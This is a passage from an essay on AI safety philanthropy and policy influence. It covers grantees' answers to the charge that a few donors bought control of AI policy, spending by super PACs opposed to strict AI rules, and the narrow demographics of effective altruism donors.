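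Grantees answer the charge in different ways. Epoch does no lobbying and makes no policy recommendations, though it advises governments on technical questions. Others can reply that their concerns are widely shared. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. It also describes the attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit this wider anxiety before it leads to laws. The poll shows that the worry is not limited to a handful of donors, but it doesn't measure how much the funded groups helped to create it.

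AI companies and their investors also spend far more on politics. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. That is ten times Metcalf's yearly figure for the fellowships. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic, by contrast, has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for safeguards.

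The comparison makes it hard to argue that safety donors have bought control of AI policy. The objection that a few rich people, on either side, have more say than everyone else still stands. A fellowship may also buy more influence per dollar than an advertisement. Funders could partly address this objection by promptly publishing every policy grant, the names of the fellows they support, and the offices where those fellows work.

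Many small donors would make a policy group harder to dismiss as a billionaire's project. But a thousand more donors from effective altruism would not make the group much more representative of the public, because people in the movement resemble one another. According to Forlini, a 2024 survey found that about 70% of them leaned left, 69% were men and 75% were white, with an average age of 32. A group trying to persuade a Republican committee chair would probably gain more from 50 conservative donors than from 500 more effective altruists.
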